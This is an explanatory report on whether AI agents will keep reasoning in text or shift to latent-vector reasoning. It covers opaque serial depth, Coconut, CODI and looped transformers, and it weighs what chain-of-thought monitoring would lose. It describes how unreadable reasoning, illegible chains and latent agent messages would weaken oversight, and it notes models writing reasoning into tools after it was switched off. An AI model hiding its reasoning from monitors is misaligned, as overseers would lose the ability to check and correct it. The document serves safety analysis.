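# Will the most capable AI agents keep working in language or shift to planning in latent space?

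## Where text enters an AI agent, and what it would mean to lose it

An AI agent is software in which a trained model works on a task step by step, using the result of each action to choose the next. The most capable general-purpose agents of 2026 run on large language models, which are programs that continue a piece of text, and they do nearly everything in text. They take instructions and work through problems in sentences, and they act by writing code and commands. Researchers are also building other kinds of agents. Some train language models to do part of their reasoning in lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. Others build robot models that turn a written request into movement, or systems that predict how a scene will change and use the predictions to choose actions. If any of these approaches replaced today's text-based agents, people could lose places where they can now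 read what an agent is doing or redirect it, and how much they lost would depend on which text disappeared.

### From tokens to tool calls

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector, which in a large model is a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses an operation called attention to add information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the software running the model samples one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. To get the next token, the software adds the new one to the end of the text and runs the model again.

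A neural network represents things internally as vectors of numbers, and the space of these vectors is its latent space. In their survey *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a sentence as tracing a path through this space, which the model projects back into words at the end. Every language model therefore already computes in latent space. The open question is how far a computation can run there before the model produces something readable.

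Developers have trained recent models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer or action is its chain of thought (CoT), and it is part of the computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from the large AI companies and several safety organisations, compares it to working memory. Within the network, a result from layer 80 can feed layer 81, at the current token or a later one, but it cannot go back to layer 1 unless the model writes a token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass. So when a problem takes more sequential steps than fit in one pass, some of them have to go through the written text.

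An agent adds tools to this loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software turns the instructions into tokens and queries the model, which produces either a final message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is structured text that specifies an action for the software to take, such as running a command. The software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the model produces its final message.

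### Four roles of text

Suppose a programmer asks such an agent to fix a failing test, a small program that checks whether another program gives the right answer. The test expects an invoice to total 10.99, but the code returns 10.98.

The programmer's request is one of several text instructions the agent receives. In Codex, the prompt is a list of items, each with a role that determines its priority. System messages rank highest, followed by developer, user and assistant messages. Before adding the user's request, the software inserts a description of what the agent may do to files and the network, the directory it is working in, and a definition of each tool. A company rule such as "never edit the tests" would also go here, as a sentence.

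Next the agent runs the test and reads the error. In its chain of thought, it might work out that the invoice has three items at 3.33, each with 10 per cent tax, and that the code rounds the tax on each item to 0.33, for 0.99 in all. Rounding once at the end gives 1.00, which accounts for the missing cent. The programmer may never see this reasoning in full. Codex receives a summary of it and an encrypted copy, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt when the agent sends it back on the next call. A model's developer can therefore have access to reasoning that its users cannot read.

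Text also serves as the agent's memory and as the medium for messages between agents. Each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so the agent's record of the job is everything written so far. When that record outgrows the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call, the software has to compact it. An early version of Codex asked the model for a written summary and continued from that. The current version gets back an encrypted item that, in Bolin's phrase, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". He does not specify whether the item decrypts to text, which matters to anyone who wants to audit what the agent carried forward. If our agent asks a second agent to find every other place that rounds tax, that message is text too, but agents could communicate in latent vectors instead. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety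 organisation, treats such communication as a change separate from latent reasoning inside one model, and expects either to make monitoring much harder.

Finally, the agent acts through text. It edits a line of code, reruns the test and reports that it passes. The edit and the commands are code, which counts as text here because people can read it. The software can also check each command against the agent's permissions before running it.

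An agent could stop using text in one of these roles and keep it in the others. It could do all its arithmetic about rounding in vectors and still take the same request and return the same one-line edit. It could also reason in plain English while relying on a memory stored in vectors, so that a reader could follow its current reasoning but could not check what it remembered from earlier. A robot can take its orders in words even if nothing about its actions is readable. Steering, meaning any method by which people direct an AI system in training or in use, relies on some of these roles more than others, so "losing text" is too coarse a description of what might happen.

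### Measuring how far a model can compute unread

Reasoning and memory can lose text by degrees. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning runs through 100,000 layers one after another, but it outputs a token after every 100, so the longest stretch of computation without text is 100 layers. If its developers run every layer twice before each token, a technique known as recurrent depth or looping, the stretch becomes 200 layers. If the model instead feeds a vector back to itself in place of each token, the stretch is the full 100,000.

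In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind formally defined this idea as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps a model can compute without passing through something people can interpret. They measure length using circuit depth from complexity theory, because there is no agreed definition of a layer. A circuit's depth is the number of elementary operations along its longest path, each taking at most two inputs. Work that can be done in parallel adds little depth. Summing 4,096 numbers takes only 12 steps, for example, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. The definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model. Finding that circuit is generally infeasible, so in practice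 researchers calculate upper bounds. By hand, they calculated bounds of 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 language models that they examined and 11,662 for the largest.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a Redwood Research paper with a close variant of the measure, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models:

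depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the number of entries in each vector, and S the length of the text in tokens; the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, vectors of 4,096 entries and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 8,200. Doubling the length of the text adds only 100. Running all the layers twice raises the depth from 8,200 to 16,400, and a thousand latent steps raise it to 8.2 million. Depths calculated by different methods are not exactly comparable, because the methods allow different operations in the circuit and Google DeepMind's automatic calculator gives figures about 28 per cent higher than hand calculations on Gemma 3. Ratios within one method are safer to use. OpenAI's chief scientist has publicly given such a ratio, saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within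 a factor of two of GPT-4's.

The measure also covers memory and messages. As long as an agent's notes to itself and to other agents are text, Sheffield and colleagues count the depth of an entire run, however long, as that of one forward pass. If the agent instead reads a stored vector, processes it and writes back a new one, each round of opaque computation can build on the last. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the number of layers and tokens then does not limit the depth.

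The measured depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to a Google model that drafts a block of tokens and then repeatedly revises the whole block, passing both the draft and a set of vectors from one revision to the next. If those vectors count as opaque, the model's depth at the maximum of 48 revisions is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it derives from, but if they count as readable, the figure is 1.1 times. In normal use the model makes 12 to 16 revisions. The team supports the lower figure with an experiment that cut the vectors down to the eight most likely tokens at each position and found no drop on tests of coding, mathematics and science.

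Sheffield and colleagues put the same model in the high-depth class. They accept a step as readable only if the model learnt in pre-training, its initial training on human-made material, to produce something people understand at that step, and only if nobody has since widened the range of outputs or altered the model to treat them as another kind of data. They doubt that translating vectors will keep working as models grow. The two teams mainly disagree over whether a translation that works today should count as making a step readable, and hardly at all over the arithmetic or this particular model. Engels and colleagues themselves warn that their result depends on design choices that keep the vectors close to word meanings.

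A low depth guarantees that long reasoning passes through text, but not that people can understand the text. Training might garble it, or a model might come to use words in private senses. Korbak and colleagues expect the habits models pick up from human writing to keep the text understandable by default, but they describe this as a tendency of current systems that later ones could lose. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that, all else being equal, developers prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning.

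People in the field call reasoning or messages in unreadable vectors "neuralese", though usage varies. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, reserves the word for long opaque chains and sets the threshold at 10,000 heavy operations, such as matrix multiplications, with no readable step in between. One forward pass of Qwen3-235B, an open model with 94 layers, has 470 such operations.

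### Planning, world models and robots

Planning means choosing actions by working out where they would lead. A language model can plan in writing, for example by noting that one edit would fix the invoice but break the refund page. Planning without writing is harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve planning problems in general, so a network of limited depth should struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

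An agent can also plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts what happens next, given the current state and an action. The agent can run several candidate actions through it, compare the predicted outcomes and take the best one. When the predictions are vectors, this is latent planning. Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts in latent space, while Google DeepMind's Genie generates scenes that a user can move around in. For the failing test, a world model of the software would predict the state of the program after each of several possible edits, and the agent would pick one without any sentence explaining the choice.

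A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and a text instruction and outputs robot actions. If the instruction is to put the red cup on the shelf, the model outputs a stream of movements, so only the instruction is text. Opaque serial depth does not measure this loss of text, since a robot model that goes from image to movement in one short pass can score very low.

### Three end states and four positions

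Three outcomes cover most of what people in this debate expect.

| End state | Instructions | Reasoning | Memory and messages | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that reason in text | text | text | mostly text | code, tool calls or movement |
| Agents that reason in latent space but take text instructions | text | vectors | text or vectors | code, tool calls or movement |
| Agents with no working text interface | goal images, vectors or reward signals | vectors | vectors | movement or other signals |

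Today's coding agents belong in the top row, while small experimental models already fit the middle row. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take a written prompt, run a fixed number of steps in which the last hidden vector becomes the next input, and then write the answer in ordinary words. An agent built this way could receive the programmer's request and return the corrected line without producing any text in between.

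The bottom row includes the word "working" because an agent might accept sentences but respond to them too unreliably for anyone to direct it that way. Software agents are unlikely to end up in that row while programs consist of code that people can read. A robot that receives a picture of the desired result and responds with movements is a more likely candidate.

There are four views on how the most capable agents will work. The first is that they will keep working in language. The second is that reasoning will move into latent space inside language models, with text remaining only as input and output. The third, held by advocates of world models, is that agents will plan by using a learned model of their surroundings to predict the consequences of their actions. The fourth is that agents will use a mixture, in which a language model handles goals and broad plans while latent or continuous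 control carries them out.

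## The case that language will remain the working medium

Researchers have already built small models that reason in vectors, so the view that the most capable agents will keep working in language is mainly a claim about reasoning and memory. Some people who hold it think text is the better medium, either for the model or for the people who oversee it. Others think only that leaving text would be expensive, because developers have built their data, training methods and products around it. The arguments about expense have better support but, unlike the others, could stop applying.

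*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists seven arguments against a transition, gathered from conversations about what the leading companies would do, but leaves the question undecided.

| Argument | Who makes it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language is a "sweet spot" that training must work hard to escape | James Chua, a safety researcher | leaving is costly |
| Models that pass vectors forward cannot train on a whole text at once | the post's writer | leaving is costly |
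| Companies and customers want to read the reasoning | the post's writer; the blogger nostalgebraist, for users | text is better for people |
| People rely on words when they think | the post's writer, cautiously | text is better for the model |
| Decades of work on recurrent language models have produced none that works at scale | the post's writer | leaving is costly |
| Deeper computation slows down each training step | the post's writer, drawing on the research group Epoch AI | leaving is costly |
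| Readable reasoning makes AI safer | Korbak, Balesni and their co-signatories | text is better for people |

### What training on text provides

Chua's argument, as the post develops it, starts from the data. In pre-training, a model reads existing text and tries to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −[log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

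where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The text therefore supplies a right answer at every position, and a trillion tokens supply about a trillion of them. Nobody has a corpus of right answers for vectors. If a model feeds itself a vector in place of a word, the only sign that the vector was a good one is that the text it writes afterwards improves. Web text also contains people's worked solutions, spelled out in words, so a pre-trained model already has some ability to reason in text before anyone trains it to. It has no comparable head start in vectors.

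Training a model to use vectors well requires tracing each vector's effect back through all the later steps. Every step multiplies the training signal by some factor. With a factor of 0.9, only about 0.00003 of the signal is left after 100 steps, and with a factor of 1.1 it grows nearly 14,000-fold. Researchers have known about this instability for 30 years. The post argues that this history is itself evidence that the problem is hard, since someone would probably have found an easy fix by now.

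Pre-training would also be much slower if the input at each position included the model's final vector from the previous position. Normally, the model can compute its predictions for all 1,000 positions of a passage at the same time, because the passage already exists. With 100 layers, that takes 100 layers of sequential work. With the vectors included, each position would have to wait for the one before it, so the same passage would take 100,000 layers of sequential work. The amount of arithmetic would hardly change, but chips that can do thousands of operations at once would have far fewer to do at any moment.

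A developer can give the idle chips other passages to work on, which compensates for slower updates until the batch reaches a critical size. Beyond that size, the returns fall sharply. Companies rarely let a training run last more than six months, which allows about 1.6 million updates at 10 seconds each, or about 800,000 at 20 seconds. This is the depth-latency argument in the table, and it applies to any design that computes for longer before each update. That includes looped transformers, although they can still process all positions in parallel because they repeat layers within each token's computation.

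Researchers have tried to avoid these costs by tracing the signal back through only the last few steps, or by training an ordinary model first and converting it afterwards. Neither approach had worked at scale when the post appeared. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes a more recent attempt, the August 2026 paper *Full-bandwidth transformer*, which fed each token's final vector into the next forward pass. The model, built on a base of a billion parameters, wrote shorter reasoning on a set of mathematics problems with no loss of accuracy, but its reasoning was no longer shorter once it had been trained to follow instructions.

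### Rounding to words

None of this shows that text is a good medium for the model itself. The main reason to think it is good is that writing tokens can keep small errors from building up. At the end of a forward pass, the model's vector only approximates its intermediate result, and writing a token replaces that approximation with an exact symbol. In the invoice example, the model may hold the total tax as something close to 0.99. Once it has written "0.99", the next pass starts from exactly those digits. A model that feeds the vector back instead carries the error forward, and every later step can add to it.

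*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares written reasoning with Coconut, a method in which a model feeds continuous thoughts back to itself. Coconut failed badly on computations that depend on keeping an exact state, which the paper attributes to noise that no rounding step clears. On tasks that required searching through possibilities, however, Coconut did better than written reasoning, scoring 97.0 per cent. The paper's explanation is that a vector can hold several approaches at once, while a written chain commits to one early.

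That result weakens but does not refute another argument for text, that sampling tokens lets a model produce varied attempts at a problem. Coconut explores several branches within a single attempt, while a model that samples tokens can make fifty separate attempts that take different routes, which matters a great deal for training. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, treats combining continuous exploration with the precision of discrete symbols as an unsolved design problem.

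Rounding a vector to a token also throws information away. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 16.6 bits, while the vector behind it contains thousands of numbers. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes written reasoning as a lossy compression of the underlying computation. Defenders of text answer that the vocabulary may already capture the distinctions that matter, so that most of what is lost was not needed. A commenter on *13 Arguments* called language "reason-complete", meaning that people have spent a very long time making it sufficient for reasoning, and that it compresses well enough for a model to skip steps while staying in words. A related comment suggested that being forced into discrete tokens might help a model reason, and the post's writer conceded in reply that there was no strong evidence either way.

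Comparing AI agents with people does not settle whether they will keep working in language. Most people think partly in words and find it useful to write things down, but Einstein reported that words played no apparent part in his thinking, and some people say they have no inner speech. A 2015 study found no link between damaged inner speech and general abilities such as attention, but it had only 11 patients and tested their inner speech only by asking them to judge rhymes silently.

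### Reinforcement learning and the record so far

To improve written reasoning with reinforcement learning (RL), a developer samples many attempts at a problem, checks the final answers, and adjusts the model to make the tokens in the successful attempts more probable. The model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, but pre-training on text makes some early successes likely. Tokens also suit RL because the model assigns each one a probability, which training can raise. A continuous thought produced by a fixed calculation is the same every time, so developers have to add randomness or train it in some other way.

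In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates OpenAI's confidence in this approach to mid-2023, when the RLSlow project showed that the company could scale up the training of reasoning models. He says that pre-trained models could then form their own chains of thought, and that much of their capability comes from this verbalised reasoning.

RL on text also assigns credit imprecisely, because it applies one score for the final answer to thousands of tokens, most of which had little effect on the outcome. A recurrent model would let developers trace credit back through its vectors more precisely. *13 Arguments* accepts this point in a reply to a commenter, but notes that simple rules of thumb might improve credit assignment for ordinary transformers too.

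So far the leading developers have stayed with text. *How AI is learning to think in secret* describes written reasoning as the default for all the most capable models. In 2025, the research organisation METR published excerpts of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's QwQ and Anthropic's Claude models also reason in tokens, as do GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

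Astra is the hardest case to classify. Fortune (2026) repeated a report by The Information that Astra uses recurrent depth, and wrote that part of Astra's reasoning is therefore not in natural language. Raschka thinks the report is probably right, but points out that OpenAI has not confirmed it and that recurrent depth only adds computation before each token. He still considers Astra a reasoning model, trained with RL to write intermediate steps, and expects the same of any language model in the foreseeable future. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the company monitors Astra's chains of thought, though the company finds them less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

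Models also sometimes write out their reasoning when developers have turned that feature off. The programmer Armin Ronacher explains that the software running a model can switch written reasoning on or off by inserting a marker that opens or closes the thinking passage. When it is off, models will sometimes write their reasoning into a custom tool named "think" if a user supplies one. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* mentions models that reason in code comments in the same situation.

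The record is less conclusive than the number of models suggests, because nearly all of them combine a transformer, pre-training on human text and RL on outcomes. They are closer to one successful recipe than to a dozen independent tests. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak says "we were lucky", recalling that ten years earlier people in the field expected agents to be networks that reasoned in high-dimensional vectors.

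RL has also not kept the text in plain English. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, QwQ and a related model, R1-Zero, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning and then gave coherent answers, while Claude models were more legible. *The unintelligibility is ours* cites the safety evaluator Apollo Research, which found that 0.55 per cent of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5. Hardly any of this counts as neuralese, because the models still write tokens, but it means that training can preserve written reasoning while making it less useful to a reader.

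### Text that others can use

People, software and other models can all use the text a language model writes. If an agent fixing invoice code leaves a note that tax should be rounded once, on the total, a programmer can read the note, a search tool can find it, and another company's model or the same company's next model can act on it. A separately trained model can't use a vector saved by the first model unless someone also trains a translator between them.

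Coding agents already depend on such notes. Programmers keep standing instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, and the files still work when a newer model replaces the one they were written for. Raschka passes on advice to delete some of the older instructions, because newer models need less guidance and old instructions can hold them back. People can see which ones to remove because the notes are in words.

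Readable reasoning also helps developers find out why a model ignored an instruction and build detectors for misuse. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a method for teaching models to reason about safety rules, uses reasoning traces as training material. A commenter on *13 Arguments* proposed letting a model reread its own chain of thought, insert a remark such as "I made a mistake here", and continue from that point, then training it on the edited version if the result improves. It is unclear how anyone would do this with vectors. A comment on *Reflections on Neuralese* calls readable reasoning "mundanely useful" and concludes optimistically that teams working purely on capability have their own reason to keep it.

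The commercial argument is weaker where users are concerned. OpenAI has withheld most of its models' reasoning since its first reasoning model, o1, and has still sold its models very widely. Pachocki says the main reason for hiding it was to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good, and a secondary one was to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs. Readable reasoning therefore has a commercial drawback too, since anyone who can see it can copy it.

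Developers also have a safety reason to keep agents reasoning in language. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring only a model's actions and final outputs was far less effective than monitoring its chain of thought, and that longer chains were easier to monitor. A company that moved its models' reasoning into vectors would lose one of its better monitoring tools. Whether companies would accept that loss depends on their priorities, and the safety benefit is not evidence that reasoning in text makes a model more capable.

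Several comments on *13 Arguments* point out that continual learning, in which a model keeps updating itself from experience after release, could move memory out of text. The model would probably store what it learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, where people couldn't read it as they can read written notes. The post's writer thought this less worrying than latent reasoning, because a model with limited serial depth would still have to write down any long chain of thought about what it had learned.

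### Whether developers could pay the cost once

Several of these arguments describe a local optimum, a position better than the nearby alternatives but not necessarily better than more distant ones. Critics reply that a company would pay to leave it only once. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year running its models, and latent reasoning would cut that by a tenth. An extra $200 million of training would pay for itself in about ten weeks. Rivals would then follow, and a commenter on *13 Arguments* expects every leading company to switch if vectors ever give meaningfully better results. The post's writer does not expect companies to forgo a large gain for long just to keep reasoning readable.

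Developers may also now lose less by moving away from language. The parallelism argument applies to pre-training, where the text already exists. In RL, the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time anyway, so a recurrent model loses much less. According to the post, companies until recently used about 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for everything after it, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply roughly equal amounts. In September 2026, the post's writer suggested that the balance might now have shifted far enough to make recurrence worthwhile, and offered this as one explanation for Astra's reported design.

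Much of the difficulty would recur with each new model, because companies pre-train from scratch on text and would face the same missing training signal and loss of parallelism. Converting a finished model would avoid some of this, but for Nanbeige, a small open looped model, conversion worked less well than training the looped design from the start. Text-based models would also keep improving. A new architecture would start with inefficiencies that engineers have already removed from transformers, so it would need a large advantage to be worth adopting.

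Published results do not yet show a gain large enough to justify giving up written reasoning. *What is neuralese?* describes the theoretical benefits as unrealised. One September 2026 study that Raschka reviews found that looping, the mildest departure, saved between 6.8 and 18 per cent of training compute, and the Nanbeige team judged that a third pass through the layers was not worth the extra compute. Savings of that size justify a small change to the architecture, but not abandoning written reasoning. Leading companies do not publish their designs, however, so a larger gain could exist without outsiders knowing about it.

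The claim that text is better for the model has weaker support. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) compares three explanations of why written reasoning helps. The text itself may carry out the reasoning, the reasoning may happen in hidden states that the text reflects imperfectly, or writing may simply give the model more sequential computation. The paper favours hidden states as a working hypothesis, partly because researchers can sometimes get the benefit of a written chain by altering the hidden states directly. It also accepts that extra computation improves results. If either of those explanations is mostly right, a more efficient way to do the same computation could replace the text. Korbak's argument is compatible with this, because it covers only transformers, and he worries most about a move to other architectures.

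A model that plans in latent space would still need some way to stop noise from accumulating over a long calculation. It could learn its own discrete symbols and round to those. The symbols would correct errors as tokens do, but error correction doesn't require them to be words that people know. The only reasons for them to resemble human language would be the training data and people's wish to read the result.

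## The case that reasoning will move into latent space inside language models

People who expect reasoning to move out of text think words are a poor medium for a model that computes in vectors. The vectors a model computes before writing a word contain far more information than the word can convey, and many of the words in a written chain of thought only keep the sentences grammatical.

### Six arguments for a transition

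*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists six reasons to expect models to start reasoning in latent space. The first is that sampling a token discards most of what the model has just computed. Paraphrasing a report by the researcher Eric Drexler, the post argues that it would be strange if the best language for machines that can use rich vectors consisted of "tokens that represent mouth noises".

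Second, companies spend a growing share of their computing power after pre-training, which weakens the efficiency argument for text. Third, researchers keep working on the problem. At least ten papers in the year before the post proposed recurrent designs or ways to convert ordinary models, although the writer admits that the scores in two of the best-known papers were not very good.

The fourth argument is an analogy with humans, some of whom seem to think for long periods without words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar et al., 2024) cites brain-imaging studies in which the regions that handle language stayed largely inactive during reasoning tasks. The comparison is loose because a language model, unlike a person, learned nearly everything it knows from text.

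The fifth argument is about gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps during training. The writer expects it to favour reasoning that stays in the weights if the model can fit enough steps into one forward pass, because reasoning steps can be combined in many more ways there than along a row of tokens. The sixth is that a model with hidden computation is strictly more powerful in the limit, because it can still write a chain of thought whenever writing works better. This argument is only about what such a model could compute, and training might never find the better method.

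Proponents also argue that reasoning in language wastes computation. Hao and colleagues point out that current models spend nearly the same amount of computation on every token, although most tokens only make the text fluent and a few require hard planning. Yu and colleagues add that at each written step the model must convert a vector into a word and back again, which requires calculating a probability for every word in its vocabulary.

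### How much a vector can carry

The argument about lost information is easy to put into numbers. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. If a vector has 4,096 entries, each stored in 16 bits, its capacity is

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

By these figures, a vector can hold as much information as about 3,900 tokens, or several pages of text. *13 Arguments* quotes a similar comparison from the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, which equates the information in a token with that in one of the vector's thousands of numbers.

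The larger figure is only an upper limit on storage. It counts every possible setting of the 4,096 numbers as a separate message, including settings that differ only in the last digit of one entry and make no difference to what the model does next. To use more of this capacity, the model would have to learn to write distinct information into the vector and read it back despite noise. Much of the vector may also repeat what is already in the prompt. Aswal and colleagues found that the influence of latent thoughts on a model's answers was often concentrated in a small number of directions within the vector. As an illustration, if 50 directions mattered and the model could distinguish 16 levels along each, the vector would carry 200 bits, equivalent to about 12 tokens and far below the limit.

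The figure of 16.6 bits per token is also a maximum, reached only if all 100,000 possible tokens are equally likely. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) found that the 5,000 most common tokens made up almost 99 per cent of the tokens in a large collection of written maths reasoning.

Sampling a token does not erase the vector behind it, because later tokens can still read that vector through attention. The token bottleneck affects only results that have to go through the layers again. A commenter on *13 Arguments* points out that a model can already pass unreadable information along the whole chain of thought, but can do only shallow computation on it. The strongest reason to replace tokens with vectors is therefore that a model could carry out a long calculation without turning each intermediate result into a word.

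### Replacing words with vectors

Hao and colleagues, working at Meta, published a method for doing this in December 2024 and named it Coconut. Where an ordinary model turns its final vector hₜ into a token, Coconut uses hₜ itself as the next input:

written step: sample xₜ₊₁ from softmax(W hₜ); next input = E(xₜ₊₁)

continuous thought: next input = hₜ

W is the table the model uses to score every token, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and E holds an input vector for each token. A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. After a fixed number of continuous thoughts, another marker switches it back, and it writes the answer.

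The team taught the model in stages, starting from written solutions. Suppose one training example is the invoice, with three written steps: the items come to 9.99, the tax is 1.00, and the total is 10.99. At first the model learns to write all three. In the next stage, two continuous thoughts take the place of the first step, and the model has to predict the other two steps and the answer. The second step then gives way to two more thoughts, and so on until only six thoughts and the answer remain. At stage k, for a solution of M steps, training reduces

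loss = −log p(steps k+1 to M, answer | question, thoughts)

Researchers disagree about what the model learns from this. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* says the model learns to compress the deleted steps into a vector. Hao and colleagues say the objective rewards a thought only for helping to predict what comes next, so the model might learn a better representation than the sentence it replaced. If they are right, a latent thought may have no equivalent sentence.

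All the 2024 experiments used GPT-2, a language model that was then five years old. In ProsQA, a test that the team built, the model reads statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus" and has to find a path through them to the right conclusion. Coconut answered 97.0 per cent of the questions correctly and used an average of 14.2 tokens, while GPT-2 trained to write out its reasoning answered 77.5 per cent correctly and used 49.4 tokens. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, written reasoning scored 42.9 per cent, Coconut 34.1 per cent, and a model trained to answer directly 16.5 per cent.

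The paper's control experiments make the ProsQA result less impressive. Accuracy was still 95.5 per cent when the team kept the staged training but removed the continuous thoughts, and 96.6 per cent when they replaced each thought with a fixed "pause" token. An earlier method that gradually deletes written reasoning reached 98.2 per cent, above Coconut. The staged training therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain on ProsQA. Written reasoning was also a weak baseline there, since it barely beat direct answers, which scored 76.7 per cent. The continuous thoughts helped more on GSM8K, where the no-thought and pause-token controls reached only 21.6 and 24.1 per cent.

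Hao and colleagues also tried training Coconut on questions and answers alone, without starting from written steps. It scored 14.4 per cent on GSM8K, slightly worse than answering directly. This is evidence against the fifth argument, at least for a model the size of GPT-2. The model learned to use its vectors for reasoning after staged training, but it did not learn to do so from questions and answers alone.

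Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blamed Coconut's shortfall on the stages, because anything the model forgets or learns badly at one stage affects the later ones. Their method uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from another version of its own computation. As the teacher, the model reads the question together with the written steps. As the student, it reads the question and then generates six continuous thoughts. Both reach the words "The answer is:", and at that colon training pulls the student's vectors towards the teacher's:

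L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

L_KD = (1/M) Σₗ |h_teacher,ₗ − h_student,ₗ|

L_teacher trains the model to predict the written steps and the answer, and L_student trains it to predict the answer after the thoughts. In L_KD, M is the number of layers and h is the vector at the colon in layer l. The weights α, β and γ balance the three losses. The teacher's text leaves out the last step because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it, and its vector would then contain little information about the reasoning.

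CODI replaces written reasoning with six vectors. With GPT-2, it scored 43.7 per cent on GSM8K, almost equal to the 44.1 per cent for written reasoning, and ran about 2.7 times as fast. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap was wider, at 55.6 per cent against 61.6. The written solutions in this comparison were mostly bare equations, a couple of dozen tokens long. A coding agent may write thousands of tokens before it acts, and these results are only weak evidence about whether vectors could replace a chain of that length.

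### Running the same layers again

To give a language model recurrent depth, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, published in February of that year, divided it into three parts. A few opening layers, P, turn the text x into vectors e. A block of layers, R, then runs r times on a working state s, and a few closing layers, C, turn the result into probabilities p for the next token:

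e = P(x)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

p = C(sᵣ)

Each pass through R also receives e, so the question directly affects every pass. The passes share the same weights, so adding more doesn't add parameters. The model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and eight distinct layers: two at the start, four in the repeated block and two at the end. With 32 passes, it computes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers before each token.

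The team chose the number of passes at random for each training batch, so that the model would work with any number, and traced the training signal back through only the last eight. They trained the model on about 800 billion tokens of text, using 4,096 graphics chips on an American government supercomputer. The model needed no special examples of reasoning, which is an advantage over Coconut and CODI. The first two attempts failed. In one, every token in a passage ended up with the same vector, and in the other, the model learned to ignore the loop.

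Huginn's performance after training depends heavily on the loop. On GSM8K, with worked examples in the prompt, it scored 34.8 per cent under strict marking with 32 passes and zero with a single pass. Some tasks need fewer passes, and on a test of everyday common sense eight were nearly as good as 32. A simple rule can stop the loop when another pass barely changes the prediction. Under that rule, the model used 3.5 more passes on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics.

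The benefit of looping is less clear than those figures suggest. The team trained an ordinary twin with the same layers and one pass through the block. After 180 billion tokens, the looped version scored 9.0 per cent on GSM8K and the twin 1.8. The two had the same number of parameters, but the looped version did more arithmetic. Geiping and colleagues estimate that pre-training Huginn took about as many operations as pre-training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. Looping therefore improved a small model's results by using much more computation, and a developer short of computing power might prefer to train a bigger model. The later study that Raschka reviewed found modest savings in training compute and is a better guide to the gain in efficiency.

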